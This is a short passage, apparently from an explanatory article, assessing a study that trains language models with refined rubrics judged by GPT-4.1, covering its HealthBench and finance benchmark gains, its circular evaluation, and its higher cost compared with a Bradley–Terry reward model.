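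Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 both to write the rubrics and to judge the policies, so that it would serve as a gold model. This means that the win rates can't reveal GPT-4.1's own errors in judging answers. The external benchmarks are a more independent check. The HealthBench score rose from 0.300 with first-draft rubrics to 0.351 with the most refined ones, and the score on a finance benchmark also improved. Experts wrote the criteria for both benchmarks, but these criteria are also rubrics, so they may favour policies trained to satisfy checklists.

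Rubrics also take more work and compute than an ordinary reward model. Each of the 5,000 medical prompts needed its own rubric, answers from strong models and several rounds of revision. Training then generated 16 responses per prompt in each of two passes, and GPT-4.1-mini had to make about 160,000 checks. A Bradley–Terry model can score responses to a new prompt immediately, but this method needs a new rubric to be written and refined first.
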